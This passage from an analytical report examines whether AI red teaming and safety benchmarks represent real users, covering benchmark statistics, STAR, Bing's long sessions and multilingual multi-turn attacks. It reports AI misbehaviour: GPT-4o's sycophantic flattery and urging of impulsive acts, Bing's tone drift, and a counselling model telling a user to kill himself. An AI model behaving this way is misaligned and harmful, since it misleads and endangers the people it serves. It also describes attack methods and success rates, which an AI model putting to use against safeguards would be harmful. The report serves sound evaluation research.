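The calculation treats each prompt as a separate trial. But benchmark makers often write many prompts from one template, and a model that refuses one version will probably refuse the others. If the prompts come in groups of ten with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, the standard correction divides their number by 1.9, so 520 prompts carry roughly as much information as 274 independent ones. The problem also affects human red teaming. Kaur would count a hundred messages from one expert as a single trial when the expert adjusts each message based on the last reply.

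A clean result also applies only to inputs like those in the test. If a model gives harmful replies only to messages that the testers never send, a test of any size can be clean while users get harmful replies every day. To extend the result to users, a developer has to show that the test inputs resemble what users send.

Kaur compared the prompts in AdvBench and HarmBench, another benchmark of harmful requests, with 9,089 opening messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of real conversations. Kaur measured similarity in vocabulary and in meaning. The benchmark prompts scored 0.18 and 0.19 for similarity to one another, but only 0.057 and 0.055 for similarity to the real messages. On further measures, the two benchmarks differed from each other about as much as they differed from the real messages, so running both does not bring a developer's tests closer to ordinary use.

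This gap is unsurprising, because the makers of these benchmarks set out to imitate attackers, while the real messages represent ordinary use. The benchmarks may closely resemble real attacks, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check them against. Still, the measurements are evidence against reading a clean AdvBench result as a failure rate for ordinary users. Opening messages are also only part of ordinary use, since someone may first mention a crisis in the twentieth message. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, which tests replayed conversations, also found that recent conversations from the company's own products gave more accurate predictions than WildChat did.

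### Who decides what counts as harm

All these calculations assume that someone can recognize a failure. In the earlier example of the apology letter, only an annotator who had lived with a controlling partner saw the harm. Suppose a developer shows the letter to 100 annotators who match its users in every respect, and two of them have had such a partner. If the developer goes by majority vote, those two will be outvoted and the developer will record the letter as harmless. The sample is proportionate, but most of the annotators lack the knowledge to judge the letter.

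Political theorists have faced this problem in debates about parliaments. Mansbridge (1999), in *Should Blacks Represent Blacks and Women Represent Women?*, separates two jobs of an assembly. When members deliberate to understand a question, the assembly needs at least one person who can speak for each group that has something relevant to add. Left-handed people, for instance, should have a voice when an assembly discusses the design of surgical instruments, because they know something that others may not. When the assembly settles a conflict between interests, each interest should carry weight in proportion to the number of people who share it.

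Deciding whether the letter is dangerous mostly requires understanding, so one well-informed annotator may be more useful than 98 others. Other decisions about assistants involve conflicting interests. A crime novelist wants frank answers about methods of suicide, but a person at risk may be safer without them. The number of people on each side arguably matters here, but a simple vote could put the convenience of a large group ahead of the safety of a small one. Mansbridge therefore combines proportionality with strong protection for minorities.

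One member of a group is often not enough, even for deliberation. Mansbridge gives several reasons, the most important being that members disagree with one another. Someone who left a controlling partner after a month may read the letter differently from someone who stayed for twenty years. People may also keep an unpopular view to themselves until others share it. Mansbridge warns against "essentialism", the assumption that all members of a group share some nature that outsiders lack. A developer that asks one survivor to speak for all survivors makes this mistake. The argument is also deliberately conditional, and is strongest where groups distrust one another or where people have not yet worked out their interests. In *Contingent Yes Revisited* (2023), Mansbridge adds that how much effort such representation deserves depends on the need for it.

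Other people can judge some aspects of a harm better than those who have lived through it. A patient, for example, knows what it is like to take a medicine but may not know whether a dose is safe. And even the fairest panel of annotators can judge only the conversations that attackers give it.

Legitimacy also depends on what happens after people give their judgement. Chasalow and Levy observe that including people in a sample does not give them power over how others use the results. Feffer and colleagues examined six red-teaming exercises from the early years of these models. All six found problematic behaviour, but none led the developer to withhold the model. Outside testers may be more willing than employees to recommend withholding a model, but they usually cannot force the developer to do so.

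### The threat-model coverage gap

Someone has to think of a harm before anyone can test for it on purpose. Security specialists use the term "threat model" for the harms, kinds of attack and settings that a test takes into account. In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation*, a short paper, the independent researcher Gaikwad (2026) argues that when a narrow group of people writes the threat model, the harms they leave out follow a pattern. Gaikwad defines the threat-model coverage gap as the difference between the population developers write a threat model for and the population that uses the system.

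The argument starts from the premise that people who write threat models choose harms and settings they know. For the standard benchmarks, these are the English language, American and British law, and Western institutions. Yu and colleagues provide some support for this premise. Of the 210 safety benchmarks they reviewed, 170 tested only risks that the makers had defined in advance. Only five dealt with problems that were well documented elsewhere but seldom covered in safety testing, such as unequal harm to vulnerable groups.

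The next premise is that a test built from a list of harms rarely reveals a harm that the list leaves out. Testers do sometimes find things they were not looking for.

If both premises hold, the missing harms will fall mainly on people whose circumstances differ from those of the authors. Gaikwad adds that automated testing cannot correct this, because it searches for harms on the existing list, and concludes that developers need evaluators from the places and situations in which people use the product. The claim would fail if, for example, the harms that English benchmarks miss turned out to be spread randomly across languages and countries. In Gaikwad's own small test, however, a model that gave no unsafe replies in English gave some in each of five other languages.

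Gaikwad looks for precedents in medicine. To protect women who could become pregnant, the US Food and Drug Administration kept them out of most early drug trials from 1977 to 1993. Companies therefore gathered their early evidence on doses and side effects mostly from men. The results could be valid for the participants without showing how a drug would affect anyone else.

Pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood, had a similar fault. Manufacturers had calibrated them mostly on people with light skin. In a 2020 study in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white patients. By then hospitals had used oximeters for decades, and other researchers had described the effect in 2005 without prompting a fix.

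Both cases show that a valid test on a narrow group can hide harm to other people. They give less support to Gaikwad's conclusion about evaluators. The drug trials lacked female subjects, and the remedy was to enrol women, regardless of who analysed the results. By analogy, a developer needs messages and situations from a wider range of people, which it might collect without hiring those people as testers. In medicine, a blood test can independently show whether an oximeter is wrong, but nothing comparable can settle whether the apology letter did harm.

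Gaikwad's example from cryptography fits the conclusion better. For about two decades, academic specialists judged security systems by their mathematics. In 1993, Ross Anderson surveyed fraud against cash machines and found that criminals had exploited faulty installation and careless procedures at the banks, and had hardly ever broken the mathematics. Researchers with other backgrounds later discovered that an attacker could work out a secret key from how long a computer took to use it or how much current it drew. The evaluators' backgrounds did affect what they looked for in this case. A person attacking a chatbot resembles both the drug-trial subject and the cryptographer, because she both supplies the situation and decides what to look for in it.

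### Objections to the argument

One reply is that a red team should consist of unusual people, chosen for their skill at breaking systems rather than their resemblance to users. Feffer and colleagues cite earlier writers who insisted that red teaming "is not an audit". Kaur's calculations show how much evidence a skilled tester can provide. Suppose that an expert's campaign succeeds against 90 per cent of dangerous models and 10 per cent of acceptable ones. A single failed campaign then favours the view that the model is acceptable by 9 to 1. A benchmark would need roughly 4,400 prompts, all without a failure, to provide as much evidence that a model's failure rate is one in 2,000 rather than one in 1,000. The figures for the expert are invented, and they assume that the expert is looking for the right harm. If the expert would fail equally often against both kinds of model, a failed campaign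 provides no evidence about which kind the model is.

The history of American crop statistics helps show when testers should be unusual. In 1862, a farming magazine asked its readers in every town to choose a man of good judgement to report on the local harvest, and the new Department of Agriculture soon adopted the method. Chasalow and Levy explain that these reporters were useful because they were unlike other farmers and could judge their neighbours' fields as well as their own. By the 1920s, the estimates had proved inaccurate, partly because neighbours misled the reporters. The department then asked farmers to report only on their own farms, so it began to matter whether those farmers resembled the others.

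Like the early crop reporters, a tester who searches for weaknesses on behalf of others needs skill more than resemblance to users. Resemblance matters when a developer treats the tester's own session as an example of how people use the product. The objection therefore holds against requiring every red team to mirror users, but not when a developer wants to estimate a failure rate. Skilled testers may not even resemble real attackers, whose methods, according to *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025), are often less sophisticated than those in academic papers. Experts also differ in what they look for, so a developer that chooses them for skill alone can still end up with a team whose members all overlook the same harms.

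A second reply is that programs are better than people at finding weaknesses. On standard benchmarks they find more, faster and at lower cost, and Gaikwad accepts this. Developers can also vary the search by adding imaginary people to an automated method. In the tests reported in *PersonaTeaming*, this raised the share of successful attacks while keeping the prompts about as diverse. If a program can write as a farmer in Kenya or a widow in Osaka, a developer may see little reason to recruit either.

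Gaikwad answers that automated methods search a list of harms and do not detect what is missing from it. This seems fair as a description of most current methods, but it is too strong as a general claim. Yu and colleagues mention research in which a language model wrote the tests and uncovered kinds of failure that nobody had anticipated. Such work is rare, and they class only two of their 210 benchmarks as looking for wholly unforeseen behaviour. A comparison that Gaikwad describes would settle the question. It would count the local harms found by an automated attacker with an English-centred list of harms and those found by people who know the local setting. Until someone runs it, more automated attempts are good evidence that the search was thorough but weak evidence that the list is complete. *Security practices in AI development* (2025) points out that, with human teams too, repeating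 a red-teaming exercise need not widen its coverage if the developer assembles the team in the same way each time.

The last reply, that gaps in testing close by themselves because developers learn from failures after release and correct the next version, is only partly right. Gaikwad agrees that such corrections work to a considerable extent, and attributes the decline in unsafe replies outside English since 2023 partly to them. But developers can correct only the failures they learn about. The public databases that record AI failures draw mostly on news reports in English, so they overrepresent harms to English speakers and underrepresent harms to people in remote or marginalized communities. If developers use these databases to update their list of harms, the new list will have some of the same gaps as the old one.

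That argument is weaker against a company that studies its own users' conversations, because it can see them in every language without waiting for a journalist or a complaint. The company still has to recognize the failures, and the pulse oximeter is a discouraging precedent, since fifteen years passed between the 2005 description of its fault and the 2020 study. The company also fixes a failure only after it has affected users. This hardly matters for a wrong date in a school essay, but a correction in the next version doesn't help someone who has already acted on dangerous advice.

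## What testers ask and what users ask

A tester can share a user's age, country and language and still send the model very different messages, because the tester wants something different from it. For example, a nurse who does paid red teaming in the evenings might ask an assistant during the day to help her write an email telling her manager that she can't work another night shift. She would read the reply carefully because she plans to send it. In the evening she might try, as instructed, to make the same assistant insult an ethnic group. A developer who saw only the evening conversations would not learn how the assistant handles the email, even though the tester is also a user.

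### Attacks beside complaints

Google DeepMind's STAR project directly compared what testers and users ask. Weidinger and colleagues collected 8,360 conversations from their 225 attackers. A program wrote the instructions for each conversation by filling in a template with up to five parameters. The instructions gave the attacker a rule from the company's safety policy to make the model break, a level of aggression, and a purpose to imitate, such as entertainment. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the program also picked a group for the model to malign, defined by race, gender or both. The attacker then chose a topic.

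The template was meant to spread attacks evenly, because testers who choose their own targets tend to return to familiar or easily exploited weaknesses. A developer can therefore pay for many more attacks without finding more kinds of failure. The project also found that annotators from a targeted group flagged more hate speech than outsiders did, but its comparison of topics concerns purpose rather than identity.

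For that comparison, Weidinger and colleagues took up to 4,000 conversations from each of four collections: STAR, two older red-teaming collections (one from Anthropic's crowdworkers and one from the DEF CON event of August 2023), and a set of 2023 conversations in which users of a company's model had flagged something it did as undesirable. Software converted each conversation into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar content. It then placed the conversations on a two-dimensional map and sorted them into 20 clusters, which reviewers named by hand. The table gives percentages for some of these clusters, calculated from the published counts.

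| Subject of conversation | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice and recommendations | 0.5% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 30.1% |
| Software and image analysis | under 0.1% | 0.3% | 0% | 13.5% |
| Help with malicious acts | 21.2% | 0.9% | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Gender bias and racism (two clusters) | 5.7% | 3.2% | 41.7% | 3.8% |
| Passwords and personal data (two clusters) | 3.5% | 25.0% | 0.4% | 3.4% |
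| Model unable to respond | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 0% | 5.3% |

Advice, software and image tasks make up almost 44 per cent of the conversations that users flagged and less than 1 per cent of the three red-teaming collections combined. Requests for help with malicious acts are more common in the red-teaming collections, but almost entirely because of Anthropic's crowdworkers. In the DEF CON and STAR collections, such requests are about as rare as requests for advice. The three groups of testers focused on different things, but all three hardly ever asked for advice.

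STAR's testers concentrated on bias because of their instructions. Anthropic and DEF CON gave their testers more freedom, but those testers also concentrated on a few areas. These were neither the areas that the organisers had named as their main targets nor the topics that users complained about.

Part of the gap exists because users and red teamers count different things as failures. The cluster of conversations in which the model was unable to respond contains 168 that users flagged, but only two of the 11,626 red-teaming conversations. A user who wants help with a spreadsheet is annoyed when the model declines, but a red teamer who has asked for something dangerous would count a refusal as a success for the model. Many of the flagged conversations about software may likewise show incompetence rather than unsafe behavior.

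People who flag conversations are also a selected group. They noticed a problem and reported it, so the flagged set will contain few false answers that users believed. (The paper's text and an appendix attribute the flagging to users, but a figure caption attributes it to the researchers.) Still, going by the ChatGPT figures that Rijo reported, advice is also a large part of ordinary use, although the categories and the product may not match DeepMind's.

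The interface also explains some of the difference. Users of many assistants can upload documents, but STAR's attackers could not, so they could not attempt certain tasks. But the contrast remains even without the software and image cluster, since advice alone accounts for 30 per cent of the flagged conversations and 0.8 per cent of the red-teaming ones.

A harder problem is that embeddings capture style as well as subject. The four collections involve different models, which reply in different styles, and red teamers may phrase things differently from users. More than 90 per cent of the advice cluster comes from real users, possibly because the software partly sorted the conversations by source. It did not do so in every cluster, since all four collections are well represented in the one on politically sensitive subjects. The exact percentages are not very reliable, but style alone seems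 unlikely to produce a gap of about forty to one. Kaur, using different data and a different method, also found that benchmark prompts were far from real users' messages.

Users also differ greatly from one another. Seegmiller and Preum (2026), in *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, sorted English opening messages from WildChat by date, by place, and by how early and how heavily people used the service. They compared the groups using MAUVE, a measure on which a score near zero means that two sets of text have little in common. Messages from different periods scored 0.54 on average, and messages from different places, such as California and Tokyo, scored only 0.05.

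They then trained small models on one group's messages and tested them on another's. When the groups differed in how early or how heavily people used the service, a model trained on messages like the test group's gave the better answer 88 per cent of the time, according to an automated judge. This result measures the helpfulness of small models, not how often a large commercial assistant will fail. But it does mean that a developer who replaces attacks with ordinary requests still has to decide whose requests to use.

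### How an assignment shapes a conversation

The same person can judge an assistant by two different standards. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people who were attacking language models, mostly in their own time, around the time ChatGPT appeared. The interviewees also used the models for everyday tasks, such as finding a recipe for crunchy sweet potato fries or learning the vocabulary of an unfamiliar problem. For these tasks they were satisfied if the model saved them time or gave them something useful, but when red teaming they wanted it to do what its makers had tried to prevent.

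Most interviewees attacked models because it was fun. Some played games with a target fixed in advance, such as making the model suggest crimes or explain how to raise the dead. Players know at once whether they have won, because the forbidden text is on the screen. The results are also easy to share, and about 100,000 people saw a playful ChatGPT rewrite of a song that one interviewee had posted. A slightly wrong answer about a pension would be a poor target, because players might not recognise the error and few people would pass it on.

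Paid work can have the same effect if it rewards violations that are easy to identify. DEF CON scored its event as a competition, and Anthropic's workers could finish faster by reusing a template. STAR paid attackers for their time to remove the incentive to rush, but advice still made up only 1.3 per cent of its sample. Changing how testers are paid may do little if they are still told to break a rule.

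Testers' conversations are also short compared with how long some users talk to an assistant about one problem. STAR's attackers spent less than 12 minutes on each conversation on average (1,614 hours for 8,360 conversations). They averaged about 16 turns, which is not short for a single session, but a user may return to the same worry every night for months, telling the assistant more each time.

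A tester also has no stake in the answer. If she asks whether to leave her job and gets an enthusiastic yes, she moves on to the next task. A user who asks the same question may have only six weeks of savings, and may not mention it because she wants to hear yes. The reply can look reasonable to the tester and still be bad advice for the user. To notice this, the tester would have to imagine the circumstances the question leaves out as she reads the reply.

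Inie and colleagues interviewed one person who had tested a counselling model almost as a user would. He described his own problems, "nothing crazy", and the model told him that he should probably kill himself. This is a single anecdote about an early system, but it shows that a model can fail gravely without being attacked.

The same output can also do more harm to someone who did not seek it. Inie and colleagues point out that a person who spends twenty turns pushing a model to produce abuse is unlikely to be shocked by it. But a leak of a stranger's private data puts that stranger at risk whatever the tester intended. Attacks therefore remain a good way to look for leaks and dangerous instructions, where the harm does not depend on the state of mind of the person typing.

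The four collections in the DeepMind comparison differ in instructions, pay, model and date, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of any one of these. A better experiment would give the same testers different assignments with the same model. They could try to get the model to break a rule in some sessions, do an ordinary task in others, and discuss a decision they actually had to make in the rest.

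### The people who write the tests

Many tests start from a dataset of prompts that somebody else wrote, so the people who design these datasets influence what later testers ask. For *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues interviewed 22 people who had created or reused red-teaming datasets. All had a background in computer science, and 15 were PhD students. Twenty of the 22 saw red teaming as a search through the enormous number of possible prompts for those that make a model fail.

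Several of these designers used "coverage" to mean how much of that space a method explores. A method can do well on this measure by finding thousands of successful prompts, even if they include none of the purposes people use the product for. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues found that "risk for whom" often went unaddressed. The designers tended to assess harm to people in general rather than to a particular population, such as older adults or teenagers.

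They also tended to choose harms that were easy to recognise. One designer, who had drawn on AdvBench, said that he mostly used requests for illegal suggestions because they were "most important and most straightforward". He considered fake news about celebrities less severe. Clear cases are easier to score when there are thousands of replies, but much advice is harmful only in a particular situation, and isolated prompts don't describe the user's situation.

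Ten of the 22 participants worked with existing datasets. One said he chose a dataset because earlier papers had used it, which made the comparison fair. This is sound scientific practice, but it means new methods are tested for the purposes that the dataset's original designers imagined. Another participant examined BeaverTails, a collection with more than 100 supposedly distinct harmful actions, and found that most of the sentences reworded the same action.

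Nineteen of the 22 tested only one prompt and one reply at a time. Such tests are simple to run and score, but they cannot detect failures that build up over a conversation. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues cite earlier research in which certain models were 71 per cent more vulnerable after five turns in English. They also argue that continued contact leads to some of the worst effects on people, such as emotional persuasion or a chatbot that keeps going after the user has asked it to stop.

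Some participants did start from the product. One said he would first ask what an application was for, such as serving an insurance company's customers, and choose his data accordingly. Four collected exchanges between people and models, but such exchanges don't necessarily reflect ordinary uses. One of the four had used forum discussions among people trying to "tame" a social chatbot.

The study is better evidence about public datasets than about testing inside large companies, because only three of the 16 people the researchers invited from industry agreed to take part. None of the 22 participants reported working with an expert from outside computer science specifically on red teaming, whereas OpenAI, for example, has consulted clinicians and other specialists. The best evidence of what companies miss is their own accounts of faults they found after release.

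### Long conversations with Bing

In February 2023 Microsoft opened a chatbot inside its search engine, Bing, to a limited group of people in more than 169 countries. Its developers had expected people to use it mainly for finding information. After a week, Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge* reported that people were also using it for "social entertainment", which the company had not fully envisioned. Some sessions had lasted two hours. In sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive or adopt a tone its designers had not intended.

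The best-known conversation was with Kevin Roose, a columnist at the *New York Times*. According to GeekWire, he was so unsettled that he could not sleep afterwards. Microsoft suggested two causes. A very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and the model sometimes copied the user's tone.

Users also found routine faults. Fortune (2023) mentions wrong answers to financial calculations and failures on basic questions about the current year. A tester could find these with a single question, but would have to keep talking to the assistant to find the change of tone.

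On 17 February, Microsoft limited users to five turns per conversation and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. It said at the time that about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages. Four days later, it said that internal testing would not typically have found such "long and intricate" sessions, and that it had opened the preview partly to discover unusual uses.

Conversations with 50 messages made up 1 per cent of the preview, which is common enough that testers would be unlikely to miss them by bad luck. If a developer drew 300 of the preview's conversations at random, the chance that none were this long would be about 5 per cent. Internal testing missed them because testers did not use the chatbot the way some people in the preview did. More staff with the same habits would probably have missed them too, but a few testers told to keep chatting all evening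 might have found the problem.

Bing's preview is an imperfect example of ordinary use. Its users had early access to a much-discussed product, and Microsoft thanked those who were "really testing the capabilities and limits of the service". It also said that producing the unwanted tone took a lot of prompting. Some of these users were in effect unpaid red teamers. Still, the preview users tried different things from Microsoft's own testers, and many had other reasons to talk at length. After Microsoft limited the length of conversations, many people asked it to bring back longer ones.

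In the week these problems appeared, 71 per cent of the people trying Bing gave its AI-generated answers a thumbs-up. Most people were asking short questions and getting acceptable answers, so their ratings did not measure how Bing behaved in the long sessions.

People can also use an assistant over a long period for private, serious matters. NPR reported that Sophie Rottenberg confided in ChatGPT for months before her death. A STAR attacker could not have reproduced those months of conversation in 12 minutes, and an instruction to make the model break a rule would have led to a different conversation from the start. Her case is an example of a use outside testers' usual assignments, but it does not show how common that use is.

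### When users approve of the failure

OpenAI found a different weakness in its testing when it updated GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company finished releasing it on 25 April, recognised the problem within two days and began restoring the previous version on 28 April.

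OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update had generally done well in automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour. The company had also run an A/B test, in which it gave a small number of users the new version and compared their ratings and usage with those for the old one. These users seemed to like the update.

OpenAI's own expert testers, who talk to each new model before release, were less comfortable, and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company had to decide whether a few subjective impressions justified holding back an update with good test scores and satisfied users. It released the update, and later called this "the wrong call". Willison (2025), a programmer who commented on OpenAI's account, thought the company's biggest mistake was giving the automated tests and the A/B test more weight than its testers' judgement.

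People inside the company had noticed something, but the decision-makers gave more weight to other evidence, so in this respect the tester pool was not the weak point. That evidence came partly from real users with their own purposes, the people a more representative pool would include. Recruiting more of them and asking the same question would have made the misleading result look stronger.

A person who is angry with her sister may well give a thumbs-up to a reply that takes her side. The rating records how she felt when she read the reply, and the company does not see any quarrel that follows. OpenAI used such ratings to train the update and believes they probably pushed the model further towards agreement. Its first explanation, quoted in the forum thread *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's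 interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

The testers deserve only some of the credit, however, because they did not identify the problem as sycophancy. Some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time and was researching emotional reliance, but it did not require new versions to pass a test for sycophancy. With a clearer assignment, the same testers might have produced a finding that was harder to dismiss than the feeling they reported.

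The safety tests had a gap similar to the one in the red-teaming collections. OpenAI says the tests that could stop a release focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users. They also included questions about suicide and health, but a person who wants encouragement for a rash decision fits neither category, because she isn't trying to misuse the model and may not mention any danger.

OpenAI has since said that behaviour problems can block a model's release even when the A/B results are good, and that it will give more weight to hands-on testing. It also acknowledged that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had a year earlier, and that this use had not been a primary focus.

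## Whether a tester's identity, language or culture changes which failures are found

Two testers with the same assignment may find different failures. Suppose an assistant writes a speech to welcome a new colleague, Mr Kim, and jokes that the office will never need its computer helpdesk again. A tester from a Korean family may hear a stereotype where another tester hears a compliment. She may also be the only one who thinks to ask for a speech about someone called Kim. Background could therefore affect which failures annotators recognise, which failures attackers get the model to produce, or both. Researchers have better evidence for the effect on annotators.

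An assistant may behave badly in Yoruba, a language of Nigeria, Benin and Togo, because nobody who speaks Yoruba tested it. It may also do so because the model was trained on too little Yoruba to follow the request. More testers would reveal this second problem but not fix it.

### Recognising a failure

Weidinger and colleagues tested recognition directly in the STAR project. In some conversations, attackers had tried to make the model produce hate speech or stereotypes about a particular group. The researchers sent most of these conversations to in-group annotators, who belonged to the group concerned, and deliberately sent others to out-group annotators, who did not. In-group annotators alone judged 59 per cent of these conversations, out-group annotators alone judged 24 per cent, and annotators of both kinds judged the remaining 17 per cent.

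In-group annotators marked the hate speech rule as definitely or probably broken in 50 per cent of cases, compared with 41 per cent for out-group annotators. If group membership made no difference, a gap this large would appear less than one time in a hundred. For the stereotypes rule, the rates were 44 and 41 per cent, a gap that chance could easily produce.

The combined result for the two rules is less clear, so the results for the separate rules are safer to use. In the October 2024 revision of their paper, Weidinger and colleagues consistently put the combined in-group rate at 45 per cent, but give the out-group rate as 30 per cent in the main text, 39 per cent in a table and 38 per cent in an appendix. The 30 is probably a slip. The p-value, which measures how easily chance could produce the gap, is 0.01 in all three places, and if a six-point gap gives that value, a fifteen-point gap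 in the same sample would give a far smaller one. Even 39 is a little odd, because out-group annotators flagged 41 per cent under each rule separately, and an average cannot be lower than both of its parts.

At those rates, in-group annotators would flag about 500 of 1,000 hate speech conversations, and out-group annotators about 410. An out-group pool could miss more than 90 of the conversations that an in-group pool would flag, because the two groups also objected to different things. In-group annotators more often flagged indirect references to their group and "positive" stereotypes such as the joke about Mr Kim. Out-group annotators seemed more likely to object when a user said something prejudiced and the model failed to challenge it. They were also more likely to pass a reply because it contained a disclaimer. An in-group-only pool might therefore miss some failures too.

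The experiment has some weaknesses. It mostly compares different conversations, since only 17 per cent went to both kinds of annotator. Matched annotators were also told in their instructions that people who belong to a group are best placed to judge harm to it, which may have encouraged them to flag more. Nobody can check the answers against an independent standard, so a higher rate shows greater sensitivity but not necessarily greater accuracy.

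Annotators also disagreed a great deal for reasons unrelated to identity. Weidinger and colleagues report a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.47 when they reduce each judgement to broken or not broken. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. If annotators marked about 45 per cent of conversations as broken, an alpha of 0.47 means that two annotators disagreed on roughly one in four. Some interpreted the instructions differently, disagreeing, for instance, about whether a short story containing a stereotype promotes it, or whether the model is to blame when an attacker tricks it.

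STAR used arbitration to try to learn from these disagreements. When two annotators' ratings were at least two steps apart on a four-point scale, a third annotator read their written explanations and gave a judgement. The explanations gave an annotator who alone had noticed something a chance to persuade the arbitrator. Where the project matched annotators to the targeted group, the arbitrator also belonged to that group.

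With two or three judgements per conversation, though, a developer cannot tell how much disagreement comes from identity and how much from carelessness. Researchers built the *DICES Dataset* (2023) partly to study this. Its 1,340 conversations have more than 2.5 million safety ratings from large, varied pools of people, nearly 1,900 per conversation on average, so an analyst can compare how whole groups judged the same reply. *Intersectionality in AI Safety* (Homan, Serapio-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) uses multilevel models for this kind of analysis. These statistical models can estimate the combined effects of traits such as gender and ethnicity, which simple averages for each trait would hide.

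The dataset's creators warn that 1,340 conversations is a small number, however many people rate them. They also say that researchers need to do more to separate sincere differences of belief from noise caused by careless rating, bad task design or unclear conversations. No developer could collect 1,900 ratings for every reply it wants to check, so the creators plan to study how many raters a conversation needs before differences between groups become visible.

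### Producing a failure

STAR also included a matching experiment for attackers. The project aimed to have in-group attackers carry out half of the attacks on each group and out-group attackers the other half. Weidinger and colleagues thought people would know the stereotypes about their own group better, so their attacks would be closer to what malicious users write.

In-group attackers made the model break the assigned rule in 26 per cent of attempts, and out-group attackers did so in 29 per cent. When breaking any rule counted as a success, the in-group rate was 41 per cent and the out-group rate was 35 per cent. Neither difference is statistically significant, and the two differences are in opposite directions.

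These results make a very large effect unlikely, but they are consistent with a moderate one. Based on the published p-values, in-group attackers could have been from 9 percentage points worse to 3 points better at breaking the assigned rule, and from 1 point worse to 13 points better at breaking any rule. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because each attacker averaged about 37 conversations and one person's attacks tend to be similar.

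A success rate also doesn't show which failures an attacker found. Suppose two testers make 100 attacks each and each succeeds 26 times. They may have got the same insult from the model repeatedly, or they may have found 52 different failures between them. A developer would gain much more from hiring both testers in the second case, but their success rates would be the same in either case. STAR's comparison of attackers therefore doesn't show whether identity changes what they find.

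The instructions may also have removed much of the effect that identity would otherwise have, because they named the group to target and out-group attackers did not have to think of it themselves. The assignments did reveal that the model's tendency to produce hate speech and stereotypes depended on particular combinations of race and gender, which a less organised search could have missed. The tendency was worse for some groups of non-white women but not for others.

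Other research adds little. Anthropic's data from 2022 are anonymous, so they cannot be used to check whether a tester's identity, language or culture changes which failures are found. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people from stereotyped groups succeeded in 52 of 82 attacks, but the study had no comparison group to show whether other people would have done worse.

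When the automated attacker in *PersonaTeaming* used only personas of ordinary users, its attacks succeeded less often than those of the method without personas, but its prompts were more varied. The researchers caution that such personas fall far short of real people's experience and can themselves be stereotypes, so the experiment is weak evidence about human testers. It does show why a study of human attackers should measure variety as well as success.

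### The same requests in other languages

Gaikwad gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta with public weights, the same 100 harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark in English, Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog. Gaikwad left 25 requests for copyrighted text out of the results because they measured ability rather than safety. For example, the model would reproduce English song lyrics but could not write fluent Yoruba ones. On the remaining 75 requests, the model gave no unsafe replies in English and between five and eight in each of the other languages, for a total of 35 unsafe replies to 375 non-English prompts.

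The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. Gaikwad's statistical test gives a p-value of 0.0013, though it treats the 375 prompts as independent when they are the same 75 requests in five languages. The difference may also be smaller than it looks, because zero failures in 75 English prompts is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 4 per cent. Of the 35 unsafe replies, 24 came from the 25 requests that HarmBench classes as contextual, which include background text for the model to use.

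No human tester took part in Gaikwad's test. One program translated the requests and another labelled the replies as safe or unsafe. In Yoruba, six of the seven unsafe replies were to contextual requests, and no Yoruba speaker had checked the labels on those six. Gaikwad accepts that the test cannot separate the effects of translation errors, wrong labels, weak training in a language and cultural differences. The results support testing in languages besides English, but they do not show that native speakers would have found more failures than the machine-translated requests revealed.

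*Multi-lingual Multi-turn Automated Red Teaming for LLMs* (Singhania, Dupuy and colleagues, 2025) extended this kind of test to whole conversations. Its system, MM-ART, translates a harmful opening message from English and sends it to the model under test. It then translates the reply back into English so an attacking model can write the next message. After five turns, a third model reads the English version and decides whether the attack succeeded.

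Across six models from 2024, attacks succeeded on average 41 per cent of the time in English, 49 per cent in Spanish, French and German, and 65 per cent in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. Singhania and colleagues report 68 per cent for the last group, but their average leaves out Arabic.

Gaikwad and others quote a more dramatic result from the same work, that models are up to 195 per cent more vulnerable outside English. That figure compares five-turn attacks in Japanese, which succeeded 62 per cent of the time against the four larger models, with single-turn attacks in English, which succeeded 21 per cent of the time. Five-turn attacks in English succeeded 36 per cent of the time, and single-turn attacks in Japanese 34 per cent. Attacks in Japanese therefore succeeded 60 to 70 per cent more often than attacks of the same length in English, and the rest of the 195 per cent comes from the longer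 conversation.

It is also surprising that Japanese came out worst, because the internet has a great deal of Japanese text. This may be partly because Meta did not officially support Japanese in its Llama models. Attacks on the 8B version of Llama 3.1, the one Gaikwad used, succeeded 27 per cent of the time in English and 65 per cent in Japanese. For Mistral Large 2, from the French company Mistral, the rates were 40 and 58 per cent. People who write in a language that a developer does not officially support still get replies.

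Singhania and colleagues also compared machine and human translations of the same harmful prompts. In Italian, Arabic and Thai, both worked about equally well, though the machine translations often succeeded slightly more. In Bengali the human translations did better, but by less than five percentage points. In most of these languages, a person who only translates someone else's attack therefore seems to add little over machine translation.

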